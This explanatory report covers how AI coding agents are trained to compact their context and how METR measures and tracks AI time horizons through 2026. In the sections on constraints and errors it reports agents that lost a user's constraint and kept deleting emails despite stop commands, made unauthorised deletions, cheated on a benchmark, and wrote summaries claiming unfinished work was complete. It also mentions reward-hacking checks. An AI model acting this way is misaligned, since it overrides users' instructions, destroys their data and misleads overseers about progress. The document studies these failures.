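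Training adds this to the usual advantage, $A = A^{\text{task}} + w\,A^{\text{comp}}$, where $w$ sets its weight. For the tokens of the summary, $A^{\text{comp}}$ is $-D$, apart from an optional baseline, so a summary that changes later behaviour a lot loses credit. For a token $a_t$ that the agent writes afterwards, it is

$$A^{\text{comp}}_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h,s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid \tilde h,s_t)}$$

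If the model gives a command's next token a probability of 60% with the full history but 20% with the summary, this term is log 3, or about +1.1. Training then makes the token more likely. The model learns to write better summaries and to act on them as if it still had the full history.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B with a 32,000-token window, training it on 300 tasks in each of two fields. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 51.1% of tasks, compared with 46.8% for a version trained on the final reward alone and 55.5% for one trained and tested with a 128,000-token window. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research through web documents, it scored 62.8%, compared with 58.2% for the final-reward version and 63.8% for the one with the larger window. Each half of the new signal worked much less well alone on SWE-bench Verified, where rewarding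 only the summaries gave 47.9% and training only the later actions gave 47.1%.

The BrowseComp-Plus test has only 150 questions and the scores varied considerably between runs, so the software result is the stronger evidence. The method also uses the agent's behaviour with the full history as its standard. If the agent was about to make a mistake, a summary that preserves its behaviour will preserve that mistake, and only the task reward discourages this.

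### Learning when to compact

If a token limit determines when an agent summarizes its context, the summary can interrupt an investigation while the agent still needs the evidence it has gathered. *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose when to summarize, for instance after it has found a bug and before it starts the repair. Before training, the model hardly ever chose to summarize, even with instructions. The researchers therefore had a stronger model monitor it and replace poor decisions, summaries and next steps before they took effect. They trained the original model to imitate 1,052 of these corrected episodes, then applied reinforcement learning with the final test result as the only reward.

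The base model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, solved 30.4% of SWE-bench Verified with its full history. Imitation raised this to 32.2% and reinforcement learning to 39.6%. Compaction accounts for only part of the gain. When the researchers ignored the trained model's compaction requests, it did 19.9 percentage points worse with a budget of $0.10 per task, but only 1.9 points worse with $4. At the larger budget, most of the improvement came from other things the model had learned, and compaction mainly made the work cheaper.

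Companies have trained models in a similar way. *Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush, 2026) describes how Cursor made summaries part of the reinforcement learning for its coding model, Composer, so that the model could learn from episodes much longer than its context window. daily.dev recounts one example in which an early version of Composer 2 took 170 turns to compile the game Doom for another type of processor. The model several times summarized more than 100,000 tokens in about 1,000.

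Some models can manage their context without such training. *Continuous Context Management* (2026) tested frontier models with tools for this purpose and found that they used much less context, but most of them did worse on the tasks.

### The training of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (November 2025) introduced the model as the company's "first model natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". In OpenAI's Codex applications, the model automatically compacts its session as it approaches the context limit, continues in a fresh window, and repeats this until the task is finished. OpenAI says the model can work coherently over millions of tokens this way.

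The phrase "natively trained" implies that compaction was part of training and not only a feature of the scaffold. OpenAI does not say whether the final reward also trained the summaries, how many windows a training episode covered, or what the compacted history contains.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent for leaving them in place. Preserving these edits matters more on long tasks, where a real user has hours to make changes.

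The new model scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 58.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 73.7% and 52.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex. OpenAI ran the new model with compaction on, but it had also changed the underlying model and used a higher reasoning setting than for the older one, so the scores do not show how much the compaction training contributed.

### Notes, cleared results and subagents

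An agent can keep information outside its context by writing it to files, as the agent in Choi's 25-hour run did with the plan and the record of decisions. *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026) also describes giving the agent tools to search its own earlier work and keeping an archive of results for later tasks. Taylor and Taylor warn that an archive can spoil a test if the agent finds an old answer there instead of working it out.

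*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) argues that methods that keep the original text can recover a detail when it turns out to matter, whereas repeated summaries lose more detail each time. In practice the advantage can be small. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. On PaperBench, this made no clear difference for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score dropped from 0.38 to about 0.24. The drop is uncertain because they used only three of the benchmark's papers, with two runs per setup. Even with the full history saved, an agent can miss a detail if nothing prompts it to look.

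A simpler method clears old tool results. In Salle and colleagues' version, the scaffold keeps the most recent 40,000 tokens of output and replaces older output with a placeholder. The names and arguments of old commands stay in the history, so the agent can see that it opened a file and open it again. This works less well for output the agent cannot reproduce, such as a web page that has since changed. Anthropic reported that clearing results improved performance on its own agentic search test by 29%. Salle and colleagues, who used clearing alongside summaries, found that it worked about as well as ordinary summaries.

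Delegation keeps much of the text out of the main history. A main agent gives part of the task to a subagent, which has its own context and returns a short result. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, trained a single agent to do something similar by branching off to handle a subtask, then folding the intermediate steps into a brief account of the outcome. Extra rewards during training encouraged it to divide the work sensibly. On research and software tasks, it matched or beat agents that kept their full history, with an active context a tenth of the size, and clearly outperformed agents that relied on summaries.

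As with any summary, the main agent cannot see what the short result leaves out. Delegation also works less well when the parts have to fit together, as gotree's commands do.

### Constraints that disappear

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta AI, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". In her account, which Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the size of her inbox triggered compaction and the agent lost the instruction. It began deleting her emails and continued despite repeated commands to stop, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also records.

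Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Context Compaction*. In 100 sessions, their agent never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but it made unauthorised deletions in 30 of them afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the user's constraint. Repeating the constraint after compaction cut the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions to 13, so an agent may still disobey a constraint that has been restored to its context.

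Across a wider set of tests by Wang and colleagues, the summaries kept only 17% of such constraints. Salle and colleagues found that summaries kept 81% in real coding sessions. The difference is probably because Wang and colleagues mostly inserted constraints into long and often unrelated histories, and used smaller models to summarise them. In the real sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

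An agent can lose instructions during compaction without much change in its benchmark score. Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating on ProgramBench, which asks them to rebuild existing software. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two. Yet the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly depended on how early compaction began, because the agents could recover their progress from the files. Cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules did not trigger it.

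Training on the final reward may not stop summaries from dropping the user's constraints. If the grader checks only whether the program works, a summary that drops a constraint gets the same reward as one that keeps it. Wang and colleagues use a separate tool to collect the constraints and attach them to every compacted history, which preserved more than 90% of the constraints.

### Errors that survive and progress that never happened

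A summary can also add something false. For example, an agent may guess that a test fails because of a missing library, and the summary may present the guess as a finding. Compaction then removes the evidence that could have contradicted it. *KEEPER* (2026) describes how such claims can persist through repeated rewriting. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in stored notes, where a faulty rule shapes later work and is then repeated in the notes about that work.

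*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. This shows how directly an entry can steer the agent, but not how often following the summary led to success. The paper proposes having a judge compare each entry with the original evidence and delete any entry the evidence does not support.

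False records of progress are especially harmful because they can end the work early. Li and colleagues found summaries that described the work as complete because tests had passed, although the program still violated an explicit requirement. In another case, an agent kept debugging a database failure that a later test had shown to be fixed. In an example from *AutoCompact*, the summary listed an unresolved syntax error but still recommended finishing, and the program then failed with a syntax error. After reinforcement learning, the summary for the same task included a final check as a next step, and the program passed.

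### Why a long run proves little

A run ends when the context window fills, unless compaction replaces earlier context with a summary. An agent that uses compaction can continue for as long as someone pays, even if its summaries are inaccurate. A run time such as OpenAI's 24-hour figure therefore shows only that the agent kept working.

Some of the longest runs in Salle and colleagues' experiments were long because the agent was stuck. With compaction set to begin at 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted its context an average of 28 times per run. In the PaperBench runs with the most compactions, the agent spent most of its time repeating the same tests and rereading the same files. Jiang and colleagues trained agents to make better use of their summaries, and those agents solved more tasks with fewer tool calls, about 146 instead of 159 on the software tasks.

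## How METR calculates a time horizon

To calculate a time horizon, METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks. An agent then attempts the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the method in March 2025 to track progress over more years than an ordinary benchmark can cover. The tasks in a benchmark tend to be about equally hard, so models fail nearly all of them at first and pass nearly all of them a few years later. After that, newer models' scores are too similar to compare. Rein, who co-wrote the paper, explains in the interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026) that anyone who wanted to follow progress over many years had to estimate informally how much harder one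 benchmark was than another. The method instead measures tasks by how long they take a person, which puts a multiple-choice question and a day's programming on the same scale.

### Where the tasks come from

METR's first task set, TH1, had 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged it to 228 (TH1.1), and Kinniment and colleagues have since reported on a newer set, TH2. TH1 and TH1.1 draw their tasks from three collections.

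Most of the longer tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR's collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. TH1 used 97 of them, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. In one, which took people 56 minutes, the agent must write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, and has to infer the conversion rules from example files.

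RE-Bench contributes a few open-ended problems in machine-learning research, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. In one, the agent gets a language model with scrambled embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. The agent has to recover as much of the original performance as it can, by analysing the damage or training the model further.

Models from before 2023 fail almost all of these tasks, so METR wrote 66 much shorter ones to measure those models. These short tasks, called software atomic actions (SWAA), take people between one and 30 seconds. In one, the model has to choose which of four files, including "credentials.txt", is most likely to contain a password. GPT-2, released in 2019, got 40% of the short tasks right.

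METR wrote the short tasks before trying any model on them, and it chose most HCAST tasks for realism rather than maximum difficulty. Some benchmark developers instead keep only the questions that current models get wrong, which biases any comparison with people. METR also keeps about 85% of TH1.1 private, so that the tasks are less likely to appear in models' training data.

### Timing the experts

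For HCAST, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks. These professionals averaged about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for completing a task and for beating other people's times.

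These experts knew their field but not the project in front of them. The paper shows how much this matters with a small test on real problems from one of METR's own code repositories. One problem took a repository maintainer five minutes and an outside contractor 81. Across the problems both groups attempted, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer, not by someone who already knows the code.

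On short tasks, the measured time includes more than the work itself. METR watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Filan raises a deeper objection to using experts' time, which is that timing only people who can do a task ignores how many people can do it. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may take about the same time for people who know how, but far fewer people know how to solve the equation. Rein replies that METR wants to leave expertise out. Models already answer science questions that few people can, yet fail at errands that anyone could finish, and he hopes that time captures something closer to the number of actions a task requires. The March 2025 paper gives him some support,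 since the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in success rates averaged across models. Part of that fit must come from the wide range of tasks, because almost any measure of difficulty would separate choosing a file from eight hours of research.

When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If two people need one hour and a third needs eight, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is three hours and 20 minutes. Completion times tend to differ by multiples, with a few people taking far longer than the rest, and the geometric mean limits the effect of those few. It also predicts models' success better than the ordinary average does.

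METR leaves failed attempts out of the mean, which discards a lot of information, since only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. It left them out because it had too few attempts per task to estimate how the chance of success grows with time, and because it thought many of the failures had little to do with the task. Some people lacked the right expertise or got bored, and the payment scheme rewarded giving up early and moving on to an easier task.

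Because METR leaves out failed attempts, it bases the length of a task that most people fail on the few who were quick enough to finish. METR expects this to make its longest tasks look shorter than they are, which would understate the models' horizons. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28–47%. The failures also make it harder to compare models directly with people. METR calculated a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half for its experts, using the same method as for models, although it paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers that figure artificially low, for the same reasons that it leaves out failures.

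If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. The estimate may draw on similar tasks or on how long someone took while checking that the task worked. TH1 relied on estimates for 21 tasks. Estimates are most common where timing people is expensive. Of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR has timed people on only five.

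METR measures human performance differently for the other two collections. The RE-Bench experts had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR assigns every task a length of eight hours and measures the quality of the result rather than the time taken. METR staff did the short tasks in a web application built for precise timing, because the usual setup adds several seconds or more to every measurement.

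### Running an agent on the tasks

METR chooses a scaffold for a new model using practice tasks that do not count towards the result. Some scaffolds are AI companies' own products, such as Codex and Claude Code, and others are simpler programs.

Most models in the March 2025 paper ran in a basic scaffold that executed one command at a time and returned the output. OpenAI's o1 struggled with this scaffold, so METR gave it a more elaborate one called Triframe. At each step, the model wrote a plan, proposed three commands that followed the plan and three that ignored it, and rated all six twice. The scaffold then ran the command with the highest average rating.

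This preparation can affect the result considerably. The team spent two to three engineer-weeks on o1 and on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made at most minor changes for the others, so some models may be more capable than their scores indicate. Changing the evaluation software can also shift a horizon. On the TH1 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 122 minutes with METR's old software and 164 minutes with the new, though the margins of error overlap widely.

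METR then runs the agent on each task in the main set, eight times in the paper and six according to its page of current measurements. Every run has a limit on tokens and time. About 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but the process usually takes a week or two because of broken software and faulty tasks.

A program scores every run, and METR converts the score to a pass or a failure. To pass an HCAST task, the agent has to reach the same target score as the human experts. To pass a RE-Bench task, it has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Good but incomplete work counts as a failure. When METR gave partial credit instead, the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from just under an hour to almost two hours. METR thinks partial credit overstates what recent models can do, because on most tasks it is easier to earn half the credit on average than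 to match an expert half the time.

METR looks for reward hacking before it accepts the scores. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review those runs and correct scores where necessary. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens, since an agent that ran out mid-task might have completed the task with more.

### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time and a success rate for every task. It assumes that an agent's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

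$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success, $t$ is the human time of the task, and log is the natural logarithm. METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each agent. If a task's human time equals $h$, the difference between the logarithms is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how steeply $p$ falls as human time increases.

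The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

With a slope of 1, a task half as long as the horizon has odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% chance of success. Because only the ratio of $h$ to $t$ matters in the model, going from 5 to 10 minutes reduces the odds by the same factor as going from 5 to 10 hours. This assumption does not hold everywhere. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time they take humans increases from 2 to 30 minutes.

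To find $h$ and $\beta$, METR looks for the values that make the agent's actual results most probable. In mathematical terms, it maximises

$$\sum_{\text{tasks}} w\,\big(S\log p+(1-S)\log(1-p)\big),\qquad w=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $S$ is the share of runs in which the agent passed the task. The sum is largest when the curve gives high probabilities to tasks that the agent passes and low ones to tasks that it fails. A confident wrong prediction costs the most. If the agent fails a task on every run, a prediction of 90% contributes −2.3 to the sum, before weighting, and a prediction of 99.9% contributes −6.9. A few unexpected failures on very easy tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve.

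The weight $w$ keeps families of similar tasks from counting too much. For example, HCAST has a family of crossword-building tasks that differ mainly in the size of the grid, and an agent that can do one can probably do others. Each task in a family of $n$ tasks gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a standalone task, instead of 16 times.

The method is a variant of item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. Exam analysts usually estimate each question's difficulty from the answers of everyone who took the test. METR instead sets each task's difficulty in advance, based on how long it takes humans, so it can calculate a model's horizon without reference to any other model. The result is also in hours rather than the abstract score an exam analysis would give.

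### A worked example

Rearranging the curve gives the human time at which an agent has any chosen chance of success $p$:

$$t_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For the 80% horizon, the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1, or one quarter. METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 on TH1.1 at 11 hours 59 minutes. The same analysis reports an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes after a correction for noise in the human times, and says that this is 9% higher than without the correction. The uncorrected figure is therefore about 70 minutes. With $h$ rounded to 720 minutes, these two horizons determine the slope:

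$$70=720\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta=\frac{\log 4}{\log(720/70)}\approx 0.59$$

A two-hour task is one sixth as long as the 50% horizon, so the odds of success are 6^0.59, or about 2.9 to 1. That is a 74% chance. A 24-hour task is twice as long as the horizon, which gives odds of 0.66 to 1 and a chance of 40%. The same calculation gives the rest of the curve:

| Human time | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.6 |
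|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 74% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

Each doubling of the human time reduces the odds of success by only about a third, so the success rate doesn't drop sharply at 12 hours. The agent should still complete many tasks longer than its 50% horizon and fail a good number of much shorter ones.

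The flat slope also widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. For the models in the March 2025 paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it is about ten times shorter. The choice of curve probably explains some of this gap, because the model's occasional failures on very short tasks flatten the slope. These numbers already include METR's March 2026 correction of a fitting mistake that had made the slopes even flatter.

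METR does not report horizons for very high success rates because the estimates would be unreliable. On this curve, the 99% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would be about 20 seconds, but one faulty task among the shortest ones could change that figure severalfold. A better estimate would need many more short tasks with almost no errors in them.

### The margin of error and the trend

The time horizon depends on which tasks METR selected. To estimate how much it would vary with a different selection, METR uses the bootstrap, a method that treats the existing data as a stand-in for all the tasks it might have used. METR draws task families at random, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks in the same way. It recalculates the weights and fits the curve again. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the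 resulting horizons form the confidence interval.

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The longest task in the set takes about 30 hours, so no results constrain the curve at the upper end of the interval. The bootstrap also treats each human time as exact, although many are estimates.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the individual horizons. If METR chose tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the ratio between two models' horizons would change much less. METR is therefore more confident in the growth of the horizon than in any one model's horizon.

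To measure that growth, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this plot means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The revised version covers 12 frontier models on TH1, from GPT-2, with a 50% horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3, with 110 minutes. The doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled about as fast, every 204 days. o3 was above the line, which suggested that progress might have sped up since 2024, but the paper included too few recent models to confirm this.

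### What a 50% horizon means for a single task

A 12-hour horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs, and it applies only to work like METR's tasks. Even on those tasks, an agent with a 50% success rate might have an even chance on every task, or it might always pass half of them and always fail the rest. METR illustrates this with GPT-5, whose 50% horizon on TH1 was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third, failed every run on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every task, only about 3% of them would have had the same result six times in a row.

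The time a person needs for a task leaves out much of what makes that task hard for an agent. In the March 2025 paper, two of the hardest tasks for their length asked the agent to work out a hidden function when each test of a guess was costly. Someone with a two-hour task for GPT-5 would learn more from its record on similar tasks than from its time horizon.

Similarly, the 80% horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that 80% of runs across many tasks will succeed. An agent may fail some tasks of that length every time, so its success rate on a particular task may differ from 80%.

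The difference also affects how much retrying would help. GPT-5 passed about two thirds of the tasks in that range at least once, so someone who retried repeatedly and could recognise a correct result might raise its success rate from roughly a half to two thirds. Retrying would have helped Claude Opus 4.6 more on the longest tasks. Cotra reports that the model reliably solved four of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and solved another ten some of the time.

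## Measured time horizons from August 2025 to November 2026

The best model METR had measured by August 2025 had a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours. By February 2026 the figure was about 12 hours, and press reports of METR's November 2026 results put the strongest models at roughly a working week. The three numbers are not directly comparable, because METR changed its task set twice during this period and warned from May 2026 that its figures for the strongest models were unreliable.

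### The releases of late 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes on TH1, the original task set. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists the previous record as 1 hour 50 minutes, held by xAI's Grok 4. OpenAI's o3 had reached 1 hour 32 minutes. The 80% horizon rose less, from 20 minutes to 25.

Some observers had thought a much bigger jump was possible. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments that time horizons would reach eight hours by then, because companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. Instead, he saw somewhat faster progress without any very large jumps. The doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically.

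In September OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming agents. METR's log of published measurements has no entry for this model. OpenAI later compared it with its successors on leaving a user's own edits intact and avoiding destructive commands, which matters in long sessions. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66 out of 1, GPT-5.1-Codex scored 0.70, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had trained for this skill, scored 0.75.

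Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the company reported observing the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours" on complex, multi-step tasks. It did not explain how it had trained the model to do this. It also announced new software for long runs, including checkpoints that let users of Claude Code, its programming scaffold, return to an earlier state, and tools that let an agent edit its context and keep notes. METR's TH1 estimate for the model was 122 minutes, slightly below its estimate for GPT-5.

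Four more models came out in November: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. METR added K2 Thinking and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to its measurements on 19 November, but did not add Gemini 3 Pro until 3 February 2026. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, since it has limited capacity and sometimes skips a release. A model's absence or late addition is therefore not evidence of how good it is.

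OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than Anthropic did about Sonnet 4.5. It started with an updated reasoning model trained on agent tasks in software engineering, mathematics, research, medicine and computer use, then trained it on everyday programming work, such as preparing and reviewing changes to a project. OpenAI says that in internal evaluations that ran for more than 24 hours, the model kept revising its code and fixing test failures until it succeeded. METR first estimated the model's TH1 horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, and two months later gave 2 hours 53 minutes for the same task set.

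Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon METR measured on TH1, at 289 minutes. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, but METR did not publish a measurement until 4 February 2026, after it had moved to the enlarged task set, TH1.1. *AGI Progress Journal*, one person's running record of these measurements, lists GPT-5.2 at 394 minutes, or about six and a half hours. That number appears to predate a correction METR made in March.

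The table gives METR's figures as of January 2026, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 122 (59–252) | not yet re-estimated |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 (81–411) | not yet re-estimated |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

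The intervals overlap heavily. Comparisons between models are more reliable than this overlap implies, but the 16-minute gap between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 is still weak evidence of a real difference.

### Why 30 hours and 122 minutes can both be right

Anthropic's 30-hour figure for Sonnet 4.5 is about 15 times as long as METR's, but the two measure different things. Anthropic's is how long the model ran on projects the company had chosen, while METR's is how long people would need for tasks of the kind in its own test set that the model completes half the time. A 30-hour run could have covered work that would take a person weeks, or it could have been mostly repeated attempts at something much shorter.

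"Maintaining focus" is also a weaker claim than finishing the work. Anthropic did not report how many such runs it started, how many produced working software, or how long the same work would have taken a person. One customer quoted in the announcement mentions "30+ hours of autonomous coding" but also does not describe a task that someone could time.

Sonnet 4.5 could have completed a task that takes a person 30 hours and still have the 122-minute horizon that METR estimated, because the success rate on METR's curve falls gradually as tasks get longer. If the slope of its curve were between those of METR's earlier models and that of Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 would have a 6% to 17% chance of success on a 30-hour task. These percentages are rough, since 30 hours is at the very edge of METR's data. But a company that started a dozen such projects could expect about one or two to succeed,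 and those are the ones it would be likely to announce.

The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's 24 hours. Both companies showed that their agents could keep going for a day or more without human intervention, which was useful to know in 2025. A customer deciding whether to hand over a two-day project would also need to know how often the agents fail.

### TH1.1 and the revised estimates

On 29 January 2026, METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The tasks it removed or changed mostly had confusing instructions, errors in their scoring, or openings for reward hacking. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on six of the original 14 but on only five of the 31, so the lengths assigned to the longest tasks now depended more on estimates.

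When METR remeasured GPT-5, its horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. The horizon rose by 11% for Opus 4.5 and 29% for o3, but fell by 57% and 35% for two versions of GPT-4, to about three and a half minutes each. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It had also changed its evaluation software, but found that this accounted for a relatively small share.

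The revision also changed how the models compared with each other. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, the measured frontier horizon grew by a factor of 2.1 on TH1 but 1.5 on TH1.1. Trends fitted across many models are less sensitive to the choice of tasks than comparisons between two models, but the choice still affects them.

METR's estimates became more precise. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 21 hours to about 12, but METR described the intervals as "still very wide" and said it was working on more long tasks.

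METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, a few of the oldest needed a different scaffold, and some were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend much. METR combined its TH1 results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new results for later models so that the trend still went back to 2019. The doubling time stayed at 196 days.

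For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on TH1 and 131 days on TH1.1. That is about a fifth shorter, which makes the growth rate about a quarter higher, though METR describes progress as 20% more rapid. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks.

### Doubling times as yearly growth

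A doubling time of $d$ days means that the horizon grows each year by a factor of

$$g=2^{365/d}$$

Small differences in $d$ lead to large differences in $g$, as METR's January 2026 trends show.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| TH1, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| TH1, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| TH1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| TH1, since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
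| TH1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The interval for the doubling time in the TH1.1 trend since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, so time horizons could be growing by a factor of anywhere from 4.8 to nearly 11 a year. The trend since 2024 is faster, but it is based on fewer models and METR published it without an interval.

The press and forecasters often quote one of these rates without saying which period it covers. *Newsroom America* attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original plot, but the March 2025 paper found seven months. Four months is closer to the trend since 2023. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, converts the seven-month doubling time into growth of about 3.3 times a year and contrasts it with the tenfold yearly growth in its title. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

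Nguyen and Fithian point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR estimates each horizon without using the model's release date, so the exponential pattern, a fairly straight line on the plot, is an empirical finding. But they also found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. By their analysis, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trends since 2023 begin with GPT-4, at three and a half minutes on TH1.1, and pass through this range, so they may overstate how fast ability grew in 2023 and 2024. The closed models of late 2025 in the first table were all well above the range.

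### Claude Opus 4.6 and the start of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR added it and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to its measurements on 20 February. The first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 870 minutes, or 14.5 hours, according to *AGI Progress Journal*. METR's March correction lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with a still wide interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The journal compared the 870-minute horizon with GPT-5.2's 394 minutes and calculated that the frontier had doubled in 49 days. The arithmetic is right, but the two models come from different companies, and the upper end of one model's interval is 12 times the lower end. The journal then fitted an accelerating curve and forecast that horizons would reach 60 hours in July 2026. It took the 60-hour figure from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress in which that horizon marks a "superhuman coder".

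Cotra, who works at METR, had made a more cautious forecast on 14 January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of a horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40. Seven weeks later she said her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

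Cotra based this on the model's successes on the longest software tasks and on some much larger projects, rather than on the 12-hour estimate, which she declined to take literally. Agents had built a web browser and a C compiler and converted a very large game to run on another system, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect and the jobs unusually well specified, but Cotra thought they went beyond what a naive reading of the models' time horizons would have suggested. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, ten months later.

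### What changed between mid-2025 and early 2026

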